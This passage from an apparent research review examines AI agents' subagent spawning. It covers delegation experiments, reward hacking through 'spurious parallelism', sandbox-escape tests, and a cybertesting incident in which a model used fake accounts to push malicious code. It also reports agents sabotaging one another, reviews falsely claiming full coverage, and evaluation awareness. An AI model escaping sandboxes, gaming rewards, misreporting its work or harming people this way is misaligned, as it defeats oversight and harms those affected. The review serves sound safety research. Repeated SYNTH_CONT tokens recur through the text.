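| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 15 | 90 | 135 | 135 | 70 |
| 20 | 90 | 180 | 120 | 33 |
| Settles at | 15 | never | 20 | about 13 |

The density model is supported only if launches in the logs fall as the number of open subagents rises, well before the budget or a cap takes effect. A population that levels off below the budget is not enough evidence, because a steady flow of outside work also produces that pattern.

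Evidence that crowding limits subagent launches would also have to hold for equal amounts of remaining work. When agents keep halving a job, launches rise and then stop because nothing is left to divide, which can look like crowding. An analyst could separate the two by comparing moments with the same amount of remaining work but different numbers of subagents.

The logs should include failed launches, because the number of successful launches levels off at a cap under any model. If the budget or cap is the only limit, attempts should keep rising with the number of agents, whereas under density dependence they should fall. Ecologists try to include failures for a similar reason. Carroll and Hannan's data on the American car industry cover 2,149 producers and over 3,000 attempts that never reached production. The logs should also start with the first launch, since incomplete histories miss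 the early rise.

For deaths, the model predicts that the failure rate per subagent first falls and then rises as density increases. An analyst would need to count failures separately from successful completions, because a subagent that finishes its task quickly and closes hasn't failed.

Changing the budget would be the clearest test. If the operator doubled it, the budget-limited population should go from 20 to 40, while the density-dependent one should stay near 13. The second prediction doesn't hold if the crowding comes from the budget itself, for instance if agents delegate less as money runs low.

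Hannan and Freeman's formula becomes the Yule process when α is 1 and β is 0, so an analyst can test statistically whether the extra flexibility improves the fit. A more flexible formula will nearly always fit past runs at least slightly better, so the analyst should also check that it predicts new ones. Data should be plentiful, since a system making 90 launches an hour would have as many launches in under six hours as there were American unions founded in 150 years.

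## Controlled experiments on delegation and on training agents to delegate

An experimenter can give identical agents the same task and change only whether they may delegate, which is not possible with labor unions or school districts. Several such experiments appeared in 2026. They mostly measure whether subagents improve the result, but they also record how many subagents an agent starts when it can choose.

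### The same programs with and without subagents

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents write whole programs and scored each program by the share of hidden tests it passed. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. In NL2Repo, the agent gets a written description of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it gets the documentation and a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, so it can compare the original's output with that of its own version.

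One agent worked alone in Codex, and another had permission to delegate, given in a single sentence that told it to delegate independent parts "when useful" and decide how many subagents to start. At most 20 could run at once. When the agent with this permission ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it delegated in every run and started a median of 7 to 10 subagents, depending on the benchmark and the subagents' model. The table compares average scores and costs per task when the subagents ran on the same model as the main agent.

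| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

(Lyu and colleagues priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the costs compare token use.)

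Subagents raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, so the extra spending brought little improvement per dollar. On ProgramBench, the lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent cost about 7 cents per percentage point, while each of the 1.2 points that subagents added cost more than $10. Delegation also gave no advantage at equal cost. After $3 of spending on those tasks, the lone agent's programs passed 67.6% of the tests, and the delegating agent's passed none.

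The size of the gain is uncertain. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and when Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the gain changed sign on 10 of the 30 ProgramBench tasks. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 8.4. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, on which the lone agent scored 13% and the delegating agent 88%. Still, the average gain was positive in all four comparisons, so it is probably real, though the evidence for the extra cost is much stronger.

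When the subagents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, the finished programs scored about 2 points below the lone agent's on both benchmarks and still cost more to produce.

The ProgramBench subagents were mostly checkers. In one set of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents. Only seven of them wrote any files, and two wrote code for the program. Nearly all the others ran the original program, noted what it did and reported back. This looks much like the earlier example in which nothing discouraged agents from starting checkers.

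### Why subagents sometimes help

Agents working alone tended to stop too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 solo runs of GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, and every run ended right after the agent's work passed one of its own checks. Many of these checks were narrow. On skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program against a running database. On atlas, another database tool, the lone agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while the delegating agent's program passed 77%.

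To test whether the extra checking explained the difference, Lyu and colleagues gave a lone agent one added instruction, which told it to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code and to check every recorded behavior before finishing. Its score on atlas rose to 75%. Across the hard ProgramBench tasks, the instruction raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, whereas subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. For this model, most of the benefit of subagents came from checks that a single agent could have run itself. The instruction did little for the two newer models, and it didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. On NL2Repo, which has no original program to compare with, an instruction to check every documented example lowered the score on all four tasks where Lyu and colleagues tried it.

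Subagents may also help because each one starts with an empty context. Lyu and colleagues took code that lone agents had been working on for 8 to 12 hours, by which time progress had slowed, and either continued the old session or had a lone agent resume work on the code with an empty context every three hours. The fresh sessions gained more in the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were close in five of them.

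The sixth comparison, on a program called delta that displays differences between files, shows how a long session can get stuck on one feature. In the hour after the split, 52 of the old session's 55 checks against the original program were about syntax highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests concerned it. The two fresh sessions looked at many more features and passed 19 and 48 more tests. Lyu and colleagues also tried fresh sessions with subagents, which did no better than fresh sessions without them at equal cost.

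Agents with subagents also tend to split code into modules with separate jobs. On delta, the lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while an agent told to use subagents aggressively produced 22 files. After each had spent about $260, the modular program passed 84.0% of the tests and the single-file program passed 75.2%. The evidence that modularity caused the higher score is weaker than the evidence for the other two explanations, because Lyu and colleagues observed the modularity but did not test its effect separately. When they gave a lone agent the same instruction to split the work into modules, it closed at most a quarter of the gap.

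Dividing the code can also do harm. On solar, a compiler, the main agent added an error check that rejected valid programs with line breaks after a string, then tested the check only on one-line programs. That run ended up passing 46% of the tests, compared with 66% for a lone agent. On lua, an interpreter, nine subagents each wrote a library, but two libraries needed information from the core that no agent had been told to provide. Splitting work more finely creates more connections between the parts to check, as the models of coordination in human organizations would predict.

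### Does the gain shrink in newer models?

On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents added an average of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues suggest that subagents help the newest model less because it already checks more when it works alone. It ran for 67 minutes on average, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and reached 88% on atlas without subagents.

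The decline is less certain than the averages suggest. On quinn, a networking library, subagents raised the oldest model's score by 18 points but lowered the newest one's by 28, because one subagent wrote a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. Without quinn, the average gain falls from 8.1 points to 4.9. On the ten hard tasks in the original random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4. The decline in the larger set comes mostly from quinn and from a few tasks like atlas, on which the oldest model had stopped very early. Newer models seem to no longer stop so early, but a typical hard task may benefit from subagents as much as before.

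On the 16 hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol started a median of four subagents, down from 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On four of these tasks, the newer model's subagents wrote between 42% and 72% of the final lines, while the older model's wrote none.

### Reviewing many files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found a much larger benefit in a different kind of work. They asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files with planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Six models did 1,200 reviews in total. The instructions required subagents in half of the reviews and forbade them in the other half.

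Requiring agents to delegate raised the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also raised the share of lines read from 67% to 87%, which probably explains most of the improvement. In the main part of the study, agents reported a defect 83% of the time when the relevant lines had entered their context and 2% of the time when they hadn't.

Lone agents read less because they stopped early, much as the lone programmers did, even though every collection fitted into a single context window. A lone agent told to open every file might have found many of the same defects for less money, but the experiment had no such group and didn't hold spending equal. File review also suits delegation better than programming does, because two agents can read different files without their work having to fit together.

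With delegation, the number of reviews that skipped at least one file fell from 342 to 195 out of 600 in each group, and the number that were misleading about it fell from about 276 to about 183. But among the reviews that skipped files, the share that hid the gap or falsely claimed full coverage rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A main agent's summary is poor evidence of what its subagents did, so finding out requires checking the logs.

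An agent can also delegate too little. When Smyth and colleagues left the choice open, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 reviews and Claude Opus 5 in none. Yet Opus 5 benefited as much as Sonnet 5 when it had to delegate, and the share of defects it reported rose from 69.7% to 95.7%. Opus 5 may have held back because of Claude Code's built-in instructions, which told it not to start subagents unless the user asked, according to a user's bug report that Smyth and colleagues cite. Its count of zero is therefore a poor baseline for how many subagents a review needs.

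### Large fan-outs and how they fail

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code (a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) on 354 tasks each, with subagents switched on and off, for a total of 2,124 runs. The products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with subagents as without. Codex used 24 million tokens per solved task with subagents and 8 million without.

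With the extra tokens, results improved on some tasks and worsened on others. On SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks need only a small fix to existing code, the share of tasks that Claude Code solved fell from 83% to 59%. On LoopsBench, which has the largest tasks in the study, it rose from 7% to 21%, though that is a rise from two tasks to six out of 28. Running agents in parallel usually didn't save time, as the average run took longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

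Agents started more subagents on harder tasks, averaging 6.7 on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium and 15.8 on hard. Much of that increase came from LoopsBench, which supplied 15% of the hard tasks but 63% of the subagents started on them. On the hard LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 subagents and Kimi Code 67, but Kimi Code had more open at once, with an average peak of 37 compared with Claude Code's 25. A monitor that recorded only the peak would wrongly rank Kimi Code above Claude Code for total growth.

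Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs with subagents switched on and labeled 804 coordination failures. The most common pattern, with 154 cases, was an agent using up its time or budget on too many subagents or too much parallel investigation. In one run, Claude Code was supposed to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It sent subagents to investigate ten areas of the program's behavior, added critics, and kept delegating until the deadline, leaving an incomplete program that couldn't be built. Kimi Code used 17 subagents to investigate the same program and none to write it, and its result passed none of the 785 tests.

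In another pattern, with 25 cases, a new subagent replaced a stalled one and had to start from scratch. In one example, Claude Code relaunched a design assignment four times with the same brief. Each replacement reread the same source code, and none produced the required program before the deadline. Such retries raise the number of subagents even though no new work has come in, so they can look like runaway growth, and they can become runaway growth if nothing limits them.

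*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 400 tasks in which the main agent has to work through subagents because it may not use tools or answer by itself. Gao and colleagues measured the average number of subagents running at once and how much faster the run finished than it would have if the subagents had taken turns. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot AI model, ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. They attribute the difference to how well the main agent divides the work, since subagents that wait for each other or repeat the same job save no time.

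When agents have no choice about delegating, even a high subagent count is little evidence that they tend to delegate. The clearest example is the Agent2Agent tasks in *Gaia2*, a benchmark by Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) that simulates a smartphone. In these tasks, other agents control apps such as the calendar and contacts, and the main agent can use an app only by asking its agent. Getting further in a task takes more of these requests, so good systems could well have higher counts just because they complete more steps. A link between success and the number of subagents in these tasks wouldn't show that extra subagents cause success, or that strong models start too many.

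### Rewarding parallelism

Training may be one reason why agents start subagents that they don't need. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a higher reward. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* report (2026) gives the main agent's reward as a sum of three terms:

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × completed subtasks

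The parallelism term rewards the main agent for starting subagents. Without it, an agent that is still bad at delegating will often do better alone, so it may keep working that way and never learn to delegate. The report calls this "serial collapse".

But a bonus for starting subagents is easy to earn without doing anything useful. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for solving a task and 0.02 points for each subagent it starts. The table compares three ways it could behave.

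| Behavior | Chance of solving the task | Expected reward with the bonus | Expected reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful subagents | 80% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Two useful and ten idle | 80% | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Two useful and ten that get in the way | 70% | 0.94 | 0.70 |

With the bonus, the agent earns more reward with ten useless subagents than with none, even if they make it fail more often. The Kimi report calls this kind of reward hacking "spurious parallelism". The third term is meant to prevent it by rewarding subtasks that subagents finish. This removes the reward for completely idle subagents, but an agent could still earn it by assigning trivial subtasks, such as listing the files in a folder.

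Moonshot AI therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the task result counted. In the example, the third behavior then gets a lower reward than the first, and further training should discourage it. The second behavior gets the same reward as the first. If the agent has already learned to start ten idle subagents, and they do no harm, a reward based only on the task result doesn't discourage it from continuing.

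On SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but did not save the most time, as one would expect if some of this habit had survived. This is weak evidence, because Qwen3.5-397B also ran many more subagents at once than the rest, and Gao and colleagues think the two models may simply respond more readily to prompts that encourage parallel work.

### Rewarding only the answer

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for web research. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, with no bonus for parallelism. The agents attempted each question several times, and training strengthened the behavior in attempts that did better than average. If two of four attempts were correct, the correct ones got a signal of about +1 and the others about −1, regardless of how many subagents they used.

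Credit is hard to assign because a subagent may return good evidence that the main agent ignores, or a false claim that the main agent corrects. During training, Wu and colleagues therefore had a judge with access to the correct answer rate each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports were not penalized when the attempt failed, and harmful ones were not rewarded when the attempt succeeded. They also divided the subagents' credit by the number of subagents that received any, so that an attempt with more of them didn't have a larger effect on training.

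On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, this method was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of training with equal credit for every agent. It also shortened the critical path by 24.5%. The critical path is the number of steps the main agent takes plus those of the slowest subagent in each batch, because the main agent has to wait for it.

A run with a shorter critical path doesn't necessarily use fewer subagents. Suppose the main agent takes 5 steps and starts four subagents that take 10 steps each in parallel. The total is 45 steps and the critical path is 15, so the nominal speedup over running every step in sequence is 3. If the main agent adds four more subagents that repeat the same work, the total rises to 85 steps and the critical path stays at 15. The nominal speedup rises to 5.7, although the answer arrives no sooner. Wu and colleagues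 warn that redundant subagents can inflate the speedup, so they read it together with accuracy and total tokens.

Training on answers alone removes the direct reward for useless subagents, but it doesn't penalize using them. A tiny gain in accuracy is still enough to favor adding another subagent, as it was with the free checkers.

### What the experiments establish about causes

Both the instructions and the model affect how many subagents an agent starts. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, Codex did not allow subagents until they added the permission sentence, and then the main agent started several in every run. With an equivalent sentence in Claude Code, Opus 5.5 started 4 to 13 subagents on four of ten ProgramBench tasks and at most two on each of the others, whereas Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 started none on either of two hard tasks. The same task can therefore lead to a dozen subagents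 or none, so a range that is normal for one model may be wrong for another.

The evidence on difficulty is less direct because no study made the same task harder while holding everything else constant. In the study by Li and colleagues, harder tasks were often also larger, and some hard tasks have one difficult part that can't be divided. The number of subagents rose with difficulty much more clearly for some products and benchmarks than for others.

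The role of the reward is the least certain. Arithmetically, a bonus for parallelism can favor useless subagents, and Moonshot AI designed against this problem. But showing that such a bonus causes over-spawning in a finished model would require training two copies of the same model, one with the bonus and one without, and counting the subagents each starts on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues compared ways of sharing credit, which doesn't test the effect of the bonus.

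These experiments also can't show whether surplus workers result from a wasteful habit left over from training or from instrumental resource acquisition. Distinguishing the two requires tests that offer agents resources they don't need for the task.

### What short runs leave out

Most of these runs lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, on one task with a fixed amount of work. No new requests arrived, so the experiments could not show whether the number of subagents fell when there was less work. Each task also started in a clean environment, so saved roles, notes and scheduled jobs could not accumulate from one task to the next. These experiments therefore could not have detected growth that continues across tasks and doesn't reverse, even if the same agents would produce it within a week.

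When Claude Code kept delegating until its time ran out, the deadline made it impossible to tell whether it would have stopped ten minutes later or continued for days. Li and colleagues also averaged their published figures over all the subagents in a run, so those figures don't give the reproduction number, though the run records they released may allow an estimate.

In their longest runs, which come closer to a system that works for days, Lyu and colleagues gave lone agents up to 20 hours on some tasks. Each time an agent stopped, it received a message to keep looking for differences from the original program. After six hours on the delta task, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's program matched the original on all 34 examples provided. The agent then began inventing its own test cases and later wrote a generator that produced 500 of them. In its last six hours, 79% of its rounds of editing and testing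 went into making its program pass such invented cases. Each round increased the number of hidden tests passed by an average of 0.006, compared with 0.69 in the first six hours.

This agent had no subagents, and its instructions didn't let it finish. But its behavior shows that an agent can keep creating work for itself long after the useful work has almost run out. If it could have delegated, it could have given each of the 500 cases to a new subagent, and the delegation tree would have looked like a large job divided sensibly.

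## Tests of whether models take more than a task needs

An agent repairing a server may need a password that nobody gave it. It could take one from a colleague's folder and finish the repair. It could also copy all twelve passwords in the folder, or save the password in its notes for later jobs. Tests of resource-seeking often count all of these as the same result. But using one unauthorized password breaks a rule while taking only what the job needs. Taking more than the job needs, or keeping something for later, is better evidence of instrumental resource acquisition.

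InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark for language models by He and colleagues, was an early attempt at such a test. In some of their first experiments, a model told to make money pursued other goals, such as copying itself. This result is hard to interpret because copies could help the model earn money. Language models have also learned from many stories in which an AI copies itself, and a model playing such an AI can write the same things as one that is really gathering resources. Tests with working tools reduce this problem because they record what an agent does.

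### Weakened sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. The agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish.

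Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all of them ordinary software development or operations jobs. The bait is a password or other credential, a file, or a simulated internet service. Anthropic tested six models without its product safeguards. The prompts never included permission to leave the sandbox, but many included pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

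Anthropic's Siren honeypot system distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. So when the newest models reached outside the sandbox, at most about one case in thirteen ended in misaligned use.

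Anthropic also ran an escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These results are strong evidence that some models will use an unauthorized resource to finish a task, and that the newest Claude models do so much less often in tests. They aren't evidence that models take more than a task can use, because the bait always helps with the task. A small change to the test could measure this directly, by putting twelve passwords in the folder outside the sandbox, any one of which would be enough, and counting how many the agent copied.

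### How much the prompt matters

The prompt's wording affected the results more than time and cost pressure did. Faisal reports a change of at most 6 percentage points in how often models reached outside when deadlines and cost warnings were removed. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or instructions to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

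Developers have good reasons to write such text. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a single agent programmed better when told to explore thoroughly. In a leaky sandbox, an agent with the same instruction may keep looking until it gets outside. Much of the reaching in Siren could therefore come from thoroughness or from misunderstanding what was permitted, which would also explain why so little of it led to misaligned use.

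When Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the prompt and added six explicit rules, models became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule told the model to stop and report when it needed something it didn't have. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. A model that strongly preferred more access would probably not stop reaching outside the sandbox so easily, though it might if it also strongly preferred to follow rules.

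### Tests that reached real systems

Some models have taken unauthorized actions on the real internet during cybersecurity tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

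The fake accounts were a resource that nobody had offered the model. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes this incident and three earlier ones to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". If that is right, the accounts were a means of completing the challenge. The challenge was also more likely than a routine job to prompt this kind of behavior, because it consisted of breaking into something.

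Anthropic later found a fourth incident in tests by the same outside partner that had built the first three. In all four, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as severe. It would have missed an agent that started fifty unneeded subagents without going online, because the software would not have picked out that agent's transcript for review.

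Results from ordinary use are similar. In a document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports violations in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and describes them as aimed at the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". That rate still allows up to 100 violations per million outputs. It also includes only violations that the monitoring could recognize, and unnecessary subagents may look like thorough work.

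### Taking more than the task can use

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models take more than a task needs. Several agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

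The agents asked for far more than the system could provide, but this is weak evidence that they were trying to get more than they needed. When others are asking 30 times a second, an agent that asks once a minute will hardly ever get a job through, so competition alone can produce this many requests even if each agent needs only one place. Agents on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Several coordinators sharing a limited pool of subagents might rush to fill it for the same reason.

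Anthropic also studied what agents do when they can't all succeed. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Agents running each of the models sabotaged each other. They disabled the others' accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing competing programs, and some of their malicious code could copy itself.

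Rewriting a program doesn't normally require control over who can log in, but in this experiment it nearly did, because the other agents kept replacing the work. The prompt didn't suggest sabotage, but the conflicting assignments made it useful, so the experiment mostly shows agents seizing what they need to finish. Their later behavior is evidence against a general drive to keep control. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, although some locked the others out first. In several episodes they held a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the program and their original assignment. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

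Agents can also request the wrong resource without trying to take more than they need. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models in the middle of a programming task chose one extra resource, such as more information or feedback from running their code. Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose feedback 95% to 100% of the time, although it was the least valuable option. On small tasks, these three did worse than they would have by choosing at random. About half of GPT-5.6's requests on small tasks were for information, but on larger tasks it mostly requested feedback. A request that doesn't fit the task may therefore just be a fixed habit, and the same could be true of a request for more subagents.

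### Keeping resources for later

These results don't measure what a model keeps after finishing its task. In the conflict over the server, the scripts that killed other programs kept running unattended, but the dispute was still going on, and agents that made peace often removed the scripts. The evidence neither supports nor rules out that models hoard resources for later use.

Testing whether an agent keeps access it no longer needs would take at least two sessions. In the first, the agent would need a password to complete a repair and would have permission to use it once. In the second, it would get an unrelated job on the same machine, with its notes carried over. A copy of the password in those notes would show that the agent had kept it. A comparison group could be told explicitly that no more work was coming, since an agent that expects another repair has an ordinary reason to save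 a password.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's estimates of how often this knowledge affects a model's choices. Investigators examined models' internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks, and a judge scored how clearly a model's recognition of the test was connected to something it did. Scores were high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction.

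XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. For Siren, 杨 writes that Anthropic isn't sure of the cause either, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

If Mythos 5.2 had the same tendencies as Mythos 5 but never misbehaved when it recognized a test, it would have had to recognize roughly 94% of the Siren scenarios to reduce misaligned use from 25.8% to 1.6%. Recognizing 43% would have reduced it only to about 15%. But the 43% figure comes from different tests, and a sandbox with a convenient hole may be easier to recognize as a test, so recognition could still explain the whole improvement.

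A test can also err by exaggerating the problem, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take things it would leave alone if it believed they belonged to someone. In an average, this error could partly cancel out the opposite one.

### An experiment that counts subagents

None of the results above counts subagents. In Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, the researchers chose the number of agents, such as three on the shared server or 45 in a search for software flaws, so the number is not evidence of what the agents preferred. The experiments on delegation did count subagents, but they did not vary task size, budget and the price of a subagent independently.

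An experiment to test whether agents create more subagents than a task needs could use file review, because the work divides cleanly and planted defects make the results easy to score. Researchers would first run the task with several fixed numbers of subagents, from none to 40, to find the point where adding another no longer uncovers more defects. They would then let the agent choose how many to use. The instructions should neither encourage nor discourage delegation, since a single sentence can change the number of subagents from zero to a dozen.

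Suppose the first stage shows that 100 files need 5 subagents and 400 files need 20. The table gives invented subagent counts for three ways an agent might choose how many to use. The first column assumes 100 files, a $20 budget and a price of 50 cents per subagent. Each later column multiplies one of these by four.

| What determines the number | Starting case | 400 files | $80 budget | $2 per subagent |
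|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| A fixed habit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The available budget | 40 | 40 | 160 | 10 |

The number of subagents in the starting case is weak evidence by itself, because a careless agent might also start 40. The changes across the columns are more informative. But an agent that uses its whole budget isn't necessarily acquiring resources, since it may take a large budget as a sign that the user wants a very thorough review. In some runs, the agent should therefore be told that the user wants to keep any unused budget.

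The price should apply to every subagent in the delegation tree. In an extra set of runs, it could apply only to subagents the main agent starts directly, to test whether the main agent avoids the price by having one subagent start the others.

After the review, the experiment should continue for an hour with no new work. The researchers would tell half of the agents that another job might follow and the other half that none would. They would then count the subagents still open, saved credentials, scheduled jobs and slots reserved under a cap. Keeping a reserve could be sensible planning for agents that expect more work, but the task would make it much harder to explain in agents told to expect none, especially if they gave something up to keep it.

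Three sizes, two budgets and three prices make 18 combinations, so 30 runs of each would be 540 runs per model. That should be enough to show large differences in the average count, but hoarding could be as rare as misaligned use now is in Siren. If it happened in 1% of runs, there would be about a 74% chance that a set of 30 contained no cases, and it would take around 300 runs under the same conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

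## Observations of running systems, including the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Most controlled experiments with agents end within hours, while developers' accounts and incident investigations cover systems that ran for days or weeks, sometimes with hundreds of agents at once. But nobody designed these systems to isolate a cause, and people mostly write about them when something has gone unusually well or badly.

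### Fifty subagents for a simple question

In June 2025, Anthropic explained how it had built Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the search, and subagents look into different parts of it at the same time. Willison quotes the company as saying that early agents made mistakes such as "spawning 50 subagents for simple queries", continuing to search for sources that didn't exist, and distracting each other with too many updates.

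Anthropic fixed these problems mainly by rewriting the instructions. *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives a guideline of one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple query, while complex research may take ten or more subagents. Fifty subagents making three calls each would make 150 calls for a question where the guideline allows at most 10. The lead agent also needed to write more specific briefs, because when it gave subagents a vague topic such as the semiconductor shortage, several of them did the same work.

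Clearer instructions mostly fixed the problem, so the early agents were probably misjudging how many subagents a task needed rather than accumulating them as a general-purpose resource. The quoted passage has no figures for how often this happened.

Even when it worked as intended, Anthropic's system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*. Delegation accounts for only part of the difference, because even a research agent working alone does much more than an ordinary chat. ZenML reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance in Anthropic's tests. If so, a developer who tunes a system for performance will probably also push it toward using more tokens.

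The guideline was advice, so the model could adapt it to the question. Software limits, such as Claude Code's caps on depth and on simultaneous subagents, are fixed, but they still hold when the agent misjudges the question.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has tested much larger systems on long programming projects. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that the first version gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. Even without the wait, agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

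Cursor then separated the roles. Planners created tasks and could start sub-planners for particular areas, workers carried out the tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's software kept hundreds of agents "from descending into chaos". The agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin also mentioned that agents occasionally ran for far too long.

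The number of tasks that planners created depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a lead agent that refused to create more than a few narrow tasks, apparently because it had too many other duties. Planners told to "generate many tasks" also tended to create only a few, but they became much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. Lin doesn't give the resulting counts, but the effect fits the experiments in which agents went from creating no subagents to creating several when one sentence gave them permission.

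Cursor also removed some of the coordinating roles it had created. An integrator, which checked and merged the agents' work, became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers waiting on it, and the judge turned out to be unnecessary. So coordinating roles in an agent system don't have to keep accumulating. But Cursor's staff removed these roles, rather than the agents, and a later version again had a specialized agent for resolving conflicts between workers.

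### A swarm that made its own work

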